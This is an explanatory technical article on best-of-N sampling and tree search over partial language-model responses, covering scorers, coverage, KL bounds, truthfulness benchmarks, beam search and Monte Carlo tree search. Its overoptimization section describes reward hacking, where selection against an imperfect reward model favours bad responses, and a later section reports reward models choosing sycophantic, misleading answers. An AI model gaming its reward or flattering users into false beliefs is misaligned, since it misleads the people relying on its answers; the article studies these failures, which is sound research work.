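# Best-of-N Sampling and Tree Search over Partial Responses in Language Models

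## What are best-of-N sampling and selection among partial responses?

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better text from a language model without changing the model. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a separate scorer scores each one, and the highest-scoring response becomes the answer. Selection among partial responses applies the same idea before the responses are complete. A program scores the beginnings of responses, drops the low-scoring ones, and has the model continue the rest. Researchers have tried these methods on mathematics, computer programs, summaries and factual questions.

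### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is a product:

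$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for generating text, calls these tokens the prefix. A prefix, or partial response, is the part of the response that exists so far, and the model may continue it in many ways. Each new token joins the prefix and affects the probabilities of all the tokens after it, so a false claim at the start of a response influences the rest of the text.

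A decoding method uses the probabilities to choose each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so one prompt can give many different responses. Raising a setting called temperature makes the draws more random (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Tokens*). When the temperature is near zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and there is little point in drawing several responses because they will be nearly the same.

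*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes best-of-N as generating $N$ independent candidates from a model and selecting the one with the highest score under a score function $s$. The model that generates the candidates is called the base policy. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions.

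$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \le N} \; s(x, y_i), \qquad y_1, \dots, y_N \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$$

With $N = 1$ this is ordinary sampling from the base policy $\pi$.

Anything that assigns the number $s$ counts as a scorer. It may be a rule that checks a final figure, a count of how many other candidates agree, or a second language model with instructions to act as judge. Very often it is a reward model, a network that learns from preferences. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, built one for a system that answered questions with the help of a web browser. They collected about 21,500 comparisons, in each of which a person saw two complete answers to one question and said which was better, and trained the reward model on some 16,000 of them. The difference between two of its scores gives the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other:

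$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

A one-point lead thus corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Nakano and colleagues then sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one the reward model ranked highest.

Selecting among partial responses also requires choosing how much text to add between selections. This unit, called a segment, can be a token, a fixed-length chunk, a sentence or a reasoning step. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that small segments allow finer guidance but multiply the branches and the computation, while large ones keep the search small but make the feedback coarser. Stepwise selection samples several candidate segments, keeps the best and continues from it. It belongs to the wider family of tree search methods, which can keep several prefixes at once. If the segment is the entire response,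 stepwise selection is best-of-N.

### One question, answered both ways

Suppose someone asks why the Moon has phases and wants three sentences. The base policy writes four complete responses, and a scorer marks each from 0 to 10. (The responses and the marks are invented.)

| | First sentence | Second sentence | Third sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The Moon shines by reflected sunlight. | The Earth's shadow hides part of it for most of the month. | The cycle takes about 29 and a half days. | 4 |
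| B | Sunlight falls on one half of the Moon at a time. | As the Moon circles the Earth, we see more or less of that half. | The cycle takes about a week. | 7 |
| C | The Earth's shadow causes the phases. | The shadow is largest at new moon. | The cycle takes about 29 and a half days. | 2 |
| D | People have watched the phases since antiquity. | Many calendars follow them. | Poets have written about them too. | 5 |

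Best-of-N returns B, which explains the phases correctly but ends with a false sentence. Two of the rejected responses gave the correct length of the cycle, but best-of-N selects a complete response and cannot combine sentences from different ones.

Now suppose each segment is one sentence. In the first round, the model writes four opening sentences, which we can take to be the same four as in the table, and the scorer gives them 6, 7, 2 and 4. The program keeps B's opening and discards the others. In the second round, the model writes four new sentences that continue B's opening. One states that we see more or less of the lit half as the Moon circles the Earth, and it scores 8. Another brings in the Earth's shadow and scores 3, and the other two are off topic. The program adds the sentence that scored 8 to the prefix. In the third round, one candidate gives the cycle as a week, one as a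 year and one as 29 and a half days, while the fourth is about tides. The scorer rates the candidate with 29 and a half days highest, so the program adds it, and the resulting answer contains no false sentences.

The model wrote twelve sentences under both methods, but the scorer ran four times under best-of-N and twelve times under stepwise selection, including eight times on unfinished responses. The example also favors stepwise selection because the imaginary scorer marks down every false or pointless sentence as soon as it appears. If it had scored the opening about antiquity highest, every later candidate would have had to continue from that sentence. A tree search could reduce this risk by keeping the two best openings.

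### Why people use these methods

Best-of-N and tree search appeal to people who train and oversee models largely because they leave the model unchanged. Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer that wants to adapt another company's language model to its drivers' feedback but can only send prompts and receive text. It can still sample and score responses. Overseers put their preferences into the scorer, which they can inspect, repair or replace separately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the reward model in best-of-N as a reranker rather than a training objective. Similarly, Wei and colleagues note that a reward permanently changes the model's parameters in reinforcement learning, but only guides a single answer in search. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists fine-tuning on the selected responses,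 called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as an optional last step of best-of-N, and Wei and colleagues report that solutions found by tree search are used the same way. These methods depend heavily on the scorer, whose errors best-of-N can magnify as $N$ grows.

### What "better" can mean

Selection increases whatever the scorer measures, which may not be what a reader cares about. For factual text, it helps to distinguish between several properties.

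*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls an answer truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. Claims must be literally true of the world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even though astrologers would accept it. A refusal such as "No comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing about the subject. A model that gave this reply to every question would therefore be perfectly truthful but useless.

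So Lin and colleagues also judge informativeness, which is whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. They loosely compare truthfulness and informativeness to precision and recall. Response D about the Moon is truthful but hardly informative. The distinction matters for selection because a scorer that rewards only the absence of falsehood will tend to pick a refusal or an empty remark if the candidates include one, which is more likely when there are more candidates.

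A response is faithful if the source text in the model's prompt, such as an article to summarise, supports what the response asserts. This is different from being true. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a passage says that water has a smell. A summary that repeats this is faithful but false, while one that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reports a real case in which a model added the correct year, 2016, to a news summary although the article never gave it. Such correct additions were rare, at least in those early systems. In the study of 500 BBC articles, more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained something the article did not support, and over 90% of the material that models added from outside the article was wrong.

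Papers define "factuality" and "hallucination" differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some authors treat the source as the "fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" only for text that conflicts with the prompt or the training data, so an answer that is merely out of date is a failure of factuality but not a hallucination.

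Evaluating responses is simpler in mathematics and programming because a machine can check whether the final number is right or the program passes its tests. The result does not depend on anyone's opinion, but a right final number does not guarantee that every step leading to it was right.

### How researchers measure these properties

The best-known test of truthfulness is TruthfulQA, which Lin and colleagues built from 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. They wrote the questions to elicit what they call imitative falsehoods, false statements that a model learns because people often write them. They tested drafts of some questions on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. Human judges rate whether each answer is true and whether it is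 informative. The best model they tested, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, gave true answers to 58% of the questions and answers both true and informative to 21%. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87%. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller GPT-3 to judge truth automatically, and it agreed with the human judges 90 to 96% of the time on answers from models it had not seen in training.

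TruthfulQA is now dated. Bang and colleagues write that the model underlying that judge is no longer available and that most papers use a multiple-choice version, in which the model rates ready-made answers. That version tells us little about methods that select among written responses. Bang and colleagues add that the questions have leaked into training data and that some of the reference answers are wrong. In January 2025 Lin and colleagues released a version with one true and one false answer per question. In their post, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, they judged that the strongest model they tried was probably close to human level. Even in this version, surface features can help identify the true answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six such features, including length and the number of negations. Without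 access to the questions, it told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the signal came from negations, which is partly natural in a test about misconceptions. Still, a scorer that happened to favour sentences with "no" and "not" could raise a TruthfulQA result even if it couldn't assess the facts.

For longer text there is FActScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, break a response $y$ into a list $A_y$ of atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and compute the share that a knowledge source $C$ supports:

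$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[\,a \text{ is supported by } C\,]$$

A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues tested models on biographies and checked the facts against Wikipedia. The model does not see the Wikipedia article, so the score measures agreement with Wikipedia as a stand-in for the truth, not faithfulness in the sense above. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Its sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so even a sentence is a rather coarse segment for cutting out falsehoods. Facts later in a biography were also less accurate. Min and colleagues suspect that early errors carry over, but they also note that early facts, such as nationality or profession, are more common in training data.

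FActScore measures only precision, so a model can improve its score by writing less, and the average excludes refusals. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, also extracts facts and checks them. Bang and colleagues report that other successors also count how many supported facts a response contains, so writing less no longer improves the score by itself.

Faithfulness is usually measured with an entailment classifier, which estimates whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of such measures, takes the source as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis, and uses the probability of entailment as the score. A variant called SummaC finds the best support in the source for each sentence of the summary and averages the results. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, the entailment score had a rank correlation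 of 0.431 with human judgements of faithfulness, while ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, got no higher than 0.197. The entailment score did best of the measures they compared, but all of them were weak, and a summary can score well by copying a sentence from the source, because the source always entails its own sentences. Maynez and colleagues also used the score to choose among summaries from four systems. Keeping the one with the highest entailment probability raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single system.

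When a question has a short answer, exact match is enough. A program compares the response, or its final part, with a reference answer. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. FaithEval, a test of faithfulness that Bang and colleagues describe, therefore reports a strict score and a looser one that accepts similar expressions. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and reports the share of correct answers both among all questions and among those the model attempted. If a selection method raises only the share among attempted questions, it may just be picking more refusals.

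## How much does best-of-N improve answers, and where does it stop?

A method that selects among partial responses has to beat best-of-N with the same base policy, the same scorer and about the same amount of computation. This can be difficult because the first few samples in best-of-N often improve answers a good deal. After that the gains shrink, and if the scorer makes mistakes, more samples can eventually make the answers worse.

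### Coverage and selection

Best-of-N gives a correct answer only if at least one candidate is correct and the scorer then ranks a correct candidate first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{a correct candidate exists}) \times P(\text{the scorer selects it} \mid \text{it exists})$$

The first factor is coverage, and the second is the success rate of selection. If each candidate is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $N$ fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

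$$\text{coverage} = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.27$, coverage is 72% for 4 samples and 96% for 10.

The 27% is the measured average rate at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, solves problems from the MATH collection of competition problems. Yet Iyengar finds that the model's coverage with 10 samples is only 61%. The formula holds for one problem at a time, and problems differ in difficulty. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, and extra attempts at those achieve little. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at half of the problems and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 25%, for which the formula gives a coverage of 94% with 10 samples, but the true coverage cannot exceed 50%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting the average rate into the formula always overstates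 coverage when success rates vary. Adding a second model may not help much either, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, a Google model.

Coverage usually keeps rising for a long time, but selection does not keep up. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, coverage eventually passed 95%, but the success rates of majority voting and of selection with a reward model levelled off at around 100 samples. On the MATH samples from that study, Iyengar puts majority voting at about 43% when coverage is 98%. The gap also appears with far fewer samples. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 candidates raised coverage on a hard set of problems from 60.3% to 68.9%, but raised the accuracy of the learned selection rule only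 from 37.87% to 37.99%.

A simple kind of scorer shows why this happens. Suppose it only accepts or rejects candidates, and the program submits one of the accepted candidates at random. The scorer accepts a correct candidate with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. Iyengar derives the chance of submitting a correct answer:

$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p)$$

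Here $s$ is the probability that the scorer accepts any one candidate, and the fraction in front is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. As $N$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the success rate approaches this share, which is its ceiling. With a fairly good scorer ($\tau = 0.9$, $f = 0.1$) and $p = 0.27$, ten samples give a success rate of 75%, and no number of samples gives more than 77%. On a harder question with $p = 0.05$, the ceiling drops to 32%, although coverage still approaches 100%. The scorer still rejects nine out of ten wrong candidates, but there are so many of them that they make up most of the accepted ones.

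Ordinary best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest graded score. Iyengar shows that the limit is then the share of correct candidates at the top of the score range. A scorer can separate good from bad answers well on average and still do badly among the top-scoring ones. Adding scorers does not always fix this, because they often make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Taking a majority vote lowered the attainable precision on that set, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

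Some methods select by agreement instead of using a trained scorer. Self-consistency samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. Bay and Yearick explain why this also levels off. If a model answers a certain question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and gives various other wrong answers the rest of the time, a vote among hundreds of samples will almost never be right. If the correct answer had the 40% share instead, the vote would almost always be right. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of self-consistency therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. According to Bay and Yearick, the vote settles within a few dozen samples, and when the most common answer is wrong, more samples only make that answer more certain to win.

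### How far best-of-N moves from the base policy

Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, but it changes which responses people see. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For every response that best-of-N might return, it compares the probability under best-of-N with the probability under the base policy, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and averages:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{best-of-}N}\left[\log \frac{P_{\text{best-of-}N}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

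KL divergence from the base policy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. A low value means the responses are still much like the base policy's, which is desirable if the base policy has abilities the scorer does not measure.

There is a simple formula for best-of-N, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Replace each response's score by its rank $u$, the fraction of the base policy's responses that score lower. If no two responses tie, the rank of a single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the highest of $N$ ranks has the density $N u^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average of $\log(N u^{N-1})$, which equals $\log N$ plus $(N-1)$ times the average of $\log u$. That average is $-1/N$, so

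$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is in general only an upper bound, although many papers used it as if it were exact. They also bound the win rate, the probability that the best-of-N response scores higher than a fresh sample from the base policy. The win rate is at most $N/(N+1)$, because the fresh sample has a one in $N+1$ chance of scoring highest among the $N+1$ responses.

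| N | Upper bound on divergence (nats) | Upper bound on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

Quadrupling $N$ quadruples the computation but adds at most about 1.4 nats of KL divergence from the base policy. Best-of-N therefore stays rather close to that policy even when it uses a lot of computation.

The formula is nearly exact when the base policy is unlikely to write the same response twice in $N$ samples, as with long answers, but it can be far off for short ones. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, because best-of-N can at most return the better output every time, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases. Short answers, such as a yes or no or a year, may be closer to this example than to an essay.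 The same paper extends the bound to selection block by block.

### Overoptimization

A reward model is perfectly accurate if it orders every pair of responses by their true quality. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that such a model is always optimal for best-of-N, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. The highest-scoring candidate is also the best one, so extra samples can never hurt. Reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to all the likely responses.

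Real reward models are far from perfect, and the usual accuracy figures can overstate their quality. Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained another reward model only on response pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The trained model ordered 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the language model under study, where guessing would give 50%. The lower figure is the relevant one for best-of-N because the candidates all come from one base policy and may be similar.

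With an imperfect scorer, the score of the selected response keeps rising with $N$ while its true quality may rise and then fall. This is overoptimization, which recent papers often call reward hacking. The classic measurements are those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements cost too much for the number of comparisons they needed, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected responses with the proxy and checked how the gold model scored them. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score of best-of-N followed the curve

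$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to $N = 1{,}000$, then tested it at $N = 60{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

Divergence grows only with the logarithm of $N$, so the gold score falls slowly after its peak as samples are added. If the peak were at 4 nats, for example, it would come at about 150 samples, and the score would return to its starting value at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Changing the base policy mattered less. A larger policy gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at nearly the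 same divergence.

Random error alone does not explain why true quality falls. Gao and colleagues consider a score that equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting the highest score favors responses with favorable noise as well as good ones, but expected quality still rises with the score. If noise and quality have equal variance, on average half of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality. For quality to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern, such as a reward model giving very high scores to some unusual kind of bad response. Such a response will seldom appear among 4 samples but probably will among 4,000.

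The number of samples that can safely be drawn depends on how much data the scorer was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and $N$ up to 8,192. They varied the number of training comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached at any $N$. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, so each further improvement takes far more data than the last. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ clearly did not fit. Their theory also implies that the divergence at the peak should grow in step with $\log M$, so for best-of-N the best $N$ should rise roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. However,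 both studies measure quality with another reward model, so their results would not show any mistake that the gold model shares with its proxies.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs theoretical cases in which best-of-N's loss relative to the best policy is at least a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error. In these cases, even a small error causes a serious loss if $N$ is large enough.

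### Remedies, and how to choose N

The obvious remedy is to stop increasing $N$ when true quality peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that expected true quality has at most one peak as $N$ grows, and presents HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding it. HedgeTune needs a calibration set of responses whose true quality is known. This requirement seems hard to avoid, because the proxy score keeps rising after the peak and so doesn't show that true quality is falling.

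Soft best-of-N keeps $N$ fixed and selects less strictly. It draws one of the candidates at random, with probabilities that increase with their scores:

$$P(\text{select } y_i) = \frac{e^{\beta s(x, y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s(x, y_j)}}$$

A very large $\beta$ gives ordinary best-of-N, and at $\beta = 0$ the scores have no effect. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the coefficient in the curve above. The evidence for soft selection is mixed. The 2025 paper finds higher true quality with a well-chosen $\beta$. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, soft selection among 75 candidates brought only a modest improvement. No single $\beta$ was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scorer error.

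Another approach is to lower the scores of unusual responses. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When the prediction is poor, the response is probably atypical, so the method subtracts a penalty from its score. In the paper's experiments, the performance of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell as $N$ increased, while the penalised version kept improving. But an excellent response may also be unusual, so the penalty must not be too large.

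All of these methods return a response even when every candidate is bad. A reward model that learns from pairs is trained only to predict which of two responses is better, so adding the same constant to all its scores would not change any comparison. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) let annotators reject all the responses. This fixes a zero point, so a positive score means that the response is acceptable for that prompt. Their method samples in small batches and stops as soon as a candidate passes a threshold. If none does, it can decline to answer or refer the question to a person. In a test on film reviews, the number of unacceptable responses that ordinary best-of-N returned more than doubled between $N = 1$ and $N = 32$. A strict threshold cut these failures by 70%, and a looser one made generation 22% faster on average.

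Rho and Lee's program is also an example of adaptive best-of-N, which spends more samples on some prompts than on others. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, draw one batch and then decide whether a second is worth the cost and the wait. They use the rank $u$ from the derivation above, which makes scores comparable across prompts. If the best candidate so far has rank $u$, the expected improvement from $n$ more samples is

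$$(1-u) - \frac{1-u^{\,n+1}}{n+1}$$

For eight more samples, this comes to 0.39 when $u = 0.5$ but only 0.03 when $u = 0.9$. The program has to estimate $u$ because it has only a few scores for each prompt. It also counts the time the first batch took, so it is less likely to continue when the server is busy. In simulations, the method reached the same reward as fixed best-of-N with a lower combined total of samples and waiting time.

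Such rules save computation, but they rely on the scorer as much as ordinary best-of-N does, and a bad response with a very high score ends the search at once. Iyengar measures the scorer's errors on a small set of tasks with known answers, and uses them to decide how much to allocate to samples, different models and checking. On new tasks, the resulting plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best allocation in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

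### Has best-of-N made answers more truthful?

Most of the results so far concern mathematics or general preference. For truthfulness, the best-known early result is from WebGPT, a question-answering system with a web browser. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues tested their largest version, with 175 billion parameters and $N = 64$, on TruthfulQA. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, better than any version of GPT-3 they tried. But unlike GPT-3, WebGPT could also search the web and had learned from human demonstrations. They did not report a TruthfulQA result for the same system without selection, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from best-of-N.

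WebGPT measured the effect of selection alone on ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Human judges preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single sample from the same model 68% of the time. This is a substantial gain, though well below the 98% possible if the reward model ranked answers exactly as a perfectly consistent judge would. The judges rated coherence and usefulness as well as factual accuracy. They judged accuracy using the references the system had collected, which can be wrong. When a TruthfulQA question asked whether a wish made about a dream will come true, WebGPT quoted an unreliable source and answered that thought can make wishes come true.

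People may also reward an answer for agreeing with them, a problem called sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied it with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. In one experiment, the reward model picked the best of up to 32 samples from an earlier Claude model. This reduced two kinds of sycophancy, giving in to a user's mistaken answer and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Sycophancy fell further when the text being scored began with a request for truthful answers, so the reward model evidently had some ability to recognise truthful answers that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

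In a second, much harder experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them by difficulty, based on how likely Claude 2 thought each was to be true. They instructed a model to agree convincingly with a user who stated the misconception, and sampled 4,096 responses to each. An ideal scorer that always ranks truthful responses first would still have returned a sycophantic response for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions. The Claude 2 reward model returned one for about 75%.

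Selection fell well short of coverage. For about three quarters of the hardest misconceptions, at least one of the 4,096 responses was truthful, but the reward model selected a truthful response for only about one quarter. It therefore failed in roughly two thirds of the cases where a truthful response was available. The test was deliberately unfavourable, since the base policy had instructions to mislead, but selection still made the responses less sycophantic. A scorer can fail when a false answer is persuasive. In direct comparisons, the reward model in this test scored the sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, this still happened for almost half of the hardest misconceptions.

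Agreement among candidates offers a way round human preferences. Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, adapt the idea of voting to open-ended answers, which seldom match word for word. Their method, HUMBR, compares every candidate with all the others and returns the one with the highest average similarity:

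$$s(y_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \Big[\, 0.6 \cdot \text{similarity of meaning}(y_i, y_j) + 0.4 \cdot \text{ROUGE-L}(y_i, y_j) \Big]$$

Fang and colleagues reason that true answers resemble one another, while invented details vary from sample to sample. They compare the answers' meaning using vectors from a separate network, and their wording using ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two answers share in the same order.

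One test used eight complete answers per TruthfulQA question, four from Llama-3.3-70B and four from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the results.

| Method | True and informative |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 69.5% |
| Universal self-consistency | 76.5% |
| HUMBR | 80.3% |
| Candidate closest to the reference answer | 81.5% |

Universal self-consistency uses a language model to pick the answer most consistent with the rest. The last row is not a true upper limit, because its method picks the candidate whose characters best match the reference and could miss a correct answer that is worded differently. Part of the gain over greedy decoding may come from pooling two models. But both agreement methods chose from the same eight candidates, so the 3.8-point difference between them is due to selection.

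The result is a little surprising because TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, and HUMBR, which selects by agreement, would be expected to return an error that most candidates share. Perhaps newer models repeat these misconceptions less often, so the true answer is now usually the most common one. Fang and colleagues did not compare their method with best-of-N using a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show which selects more truthful answers from the same candidates.

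## How is a response selected piece by piece?

Best-of-N generates every response in full, even one that goes wrong in its first sentence. Methods that select among partial responses are meant to avoid this wasted computation. The simplest method keeps one partial response, or prefix, at a time. Others keep several prefixes or can return to one they rejected earlier, which usually takes more computation.

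### Stepwise selection and beam search

Stepwise selection, the method in the example about the Moon, adds the best of $K$ candidate segments to the prefix in each round. Every choice is final, so the program cannot remove a false sentence, although the model may correct it later.

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping $B$ prefixes. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, used it to search for chains of logical deductions:

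1. Sample $P$ candidate first segments and keep the $B$ with the highest scores.
2. Sample $P$ continuations of each of these prefixes, which gives $B \times P$ longer prefixes.
3. Score all of them and keep the best $B$, regardless of which prefix they came from.
4. Repeat until all the remaining responses are complete, then return the best one.

Their scorer was a fine-tuned language model that read an unfinished chain and gave the probability that its steps were correct. With a beam width of one, beam search is the same as stepwise selection. With a larger width $B$, it also keeps the second-best opening, but only while that opening's continuations rank among the best $B$. After a few rounds, all the surviving prefixes may share one opening, and the search cannot return to any other. In the experiments of *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (2024), beam search was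 less accurate than two methods that can backtrack, which the paper attributes to errors that beam search could no longer correct.

A variant called REBASE, from *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), has no fixed cut-off. It divides a budget of $M$ continuations among the prefixes according to their scores. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reward Barrier*, give the rule for the number of continuations $W_j$ of a prefix with score $R_j$:

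$$W_j = \text{Round}\left(M\,\frac{e^{R_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T}}\right)$$

If three prefixes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, they get 6, 2 and 0 continuations from a budget of 8 at $T = 0.2$. A higher $T$ spreads the budget more evenly.

### Greedy best-first search

Beam search compares only prefixes from the same round. Greedy best-first search also keeps the older ones, in a list called the frontier:

1. Put the empty prefix on the frontier.
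2. Take the highest-scoring prefix off the frontier and sample $K$ continuations of it.
3. Score the continuations and add them to the frontier.
4. Repeat until the search reaches a complete response.

If all the continuations of a promising opening get low scores, the highest-scoring prefix on the frontier may be one from several rounds earlier, in which case the search resumes there. If the program kept only the newest $K$ candidates on the frontier, the method would again be stepwise selection.

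Best-first search may never finish a response because it compares short prefixes with long ones. If scores tend to fall as a response grows, perhaps because each new step is another chance to find a fault, the search keeps returning to short prefixes. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested best-first search on mathematics problems with $K = 8$, and it reached a final answer only 53% of the time. Adjusting the scores for depth raised this to 57%, while beam search and best-of-8 each finished more than 96% of the time.

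### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which became well known through programs for board games, keeps the whole tree of prefixes. For each prefix it records how often the search has passed through it and how well the results scored. One iteration has four phases:

1. **Selection.** Start at the prompt and move down the tree, choosing one continuation at each level, until reaching a prefix that has no continuations yet.
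2. **Expansion.** Sample new continuations of that prefix and add them to the tree.
3. **Rollout.** Let the base policy continue from a new prefix to the end, and score the finished response.
4. **Backpropagation.** Go back up the path, add one visit to every prefix on it, and update its average score.

In the selection phase, the program usually chooses the continuation $a$ of prefix $s$ that maximises an upper confidence bound:

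$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the continuation's average score so far, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the prefix, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search then chose this continuation. The second term is large for continuations that the search has rarely tried. Suppose one continuation averages 0.8 over ten visits and another averages 0.6 over two. With $c = 0.5$, their bounds are 1.05 and 1.16, so the search chooses the second. With $c = 0.1$, they are 0.85 and 0.71, so it chooses the first.

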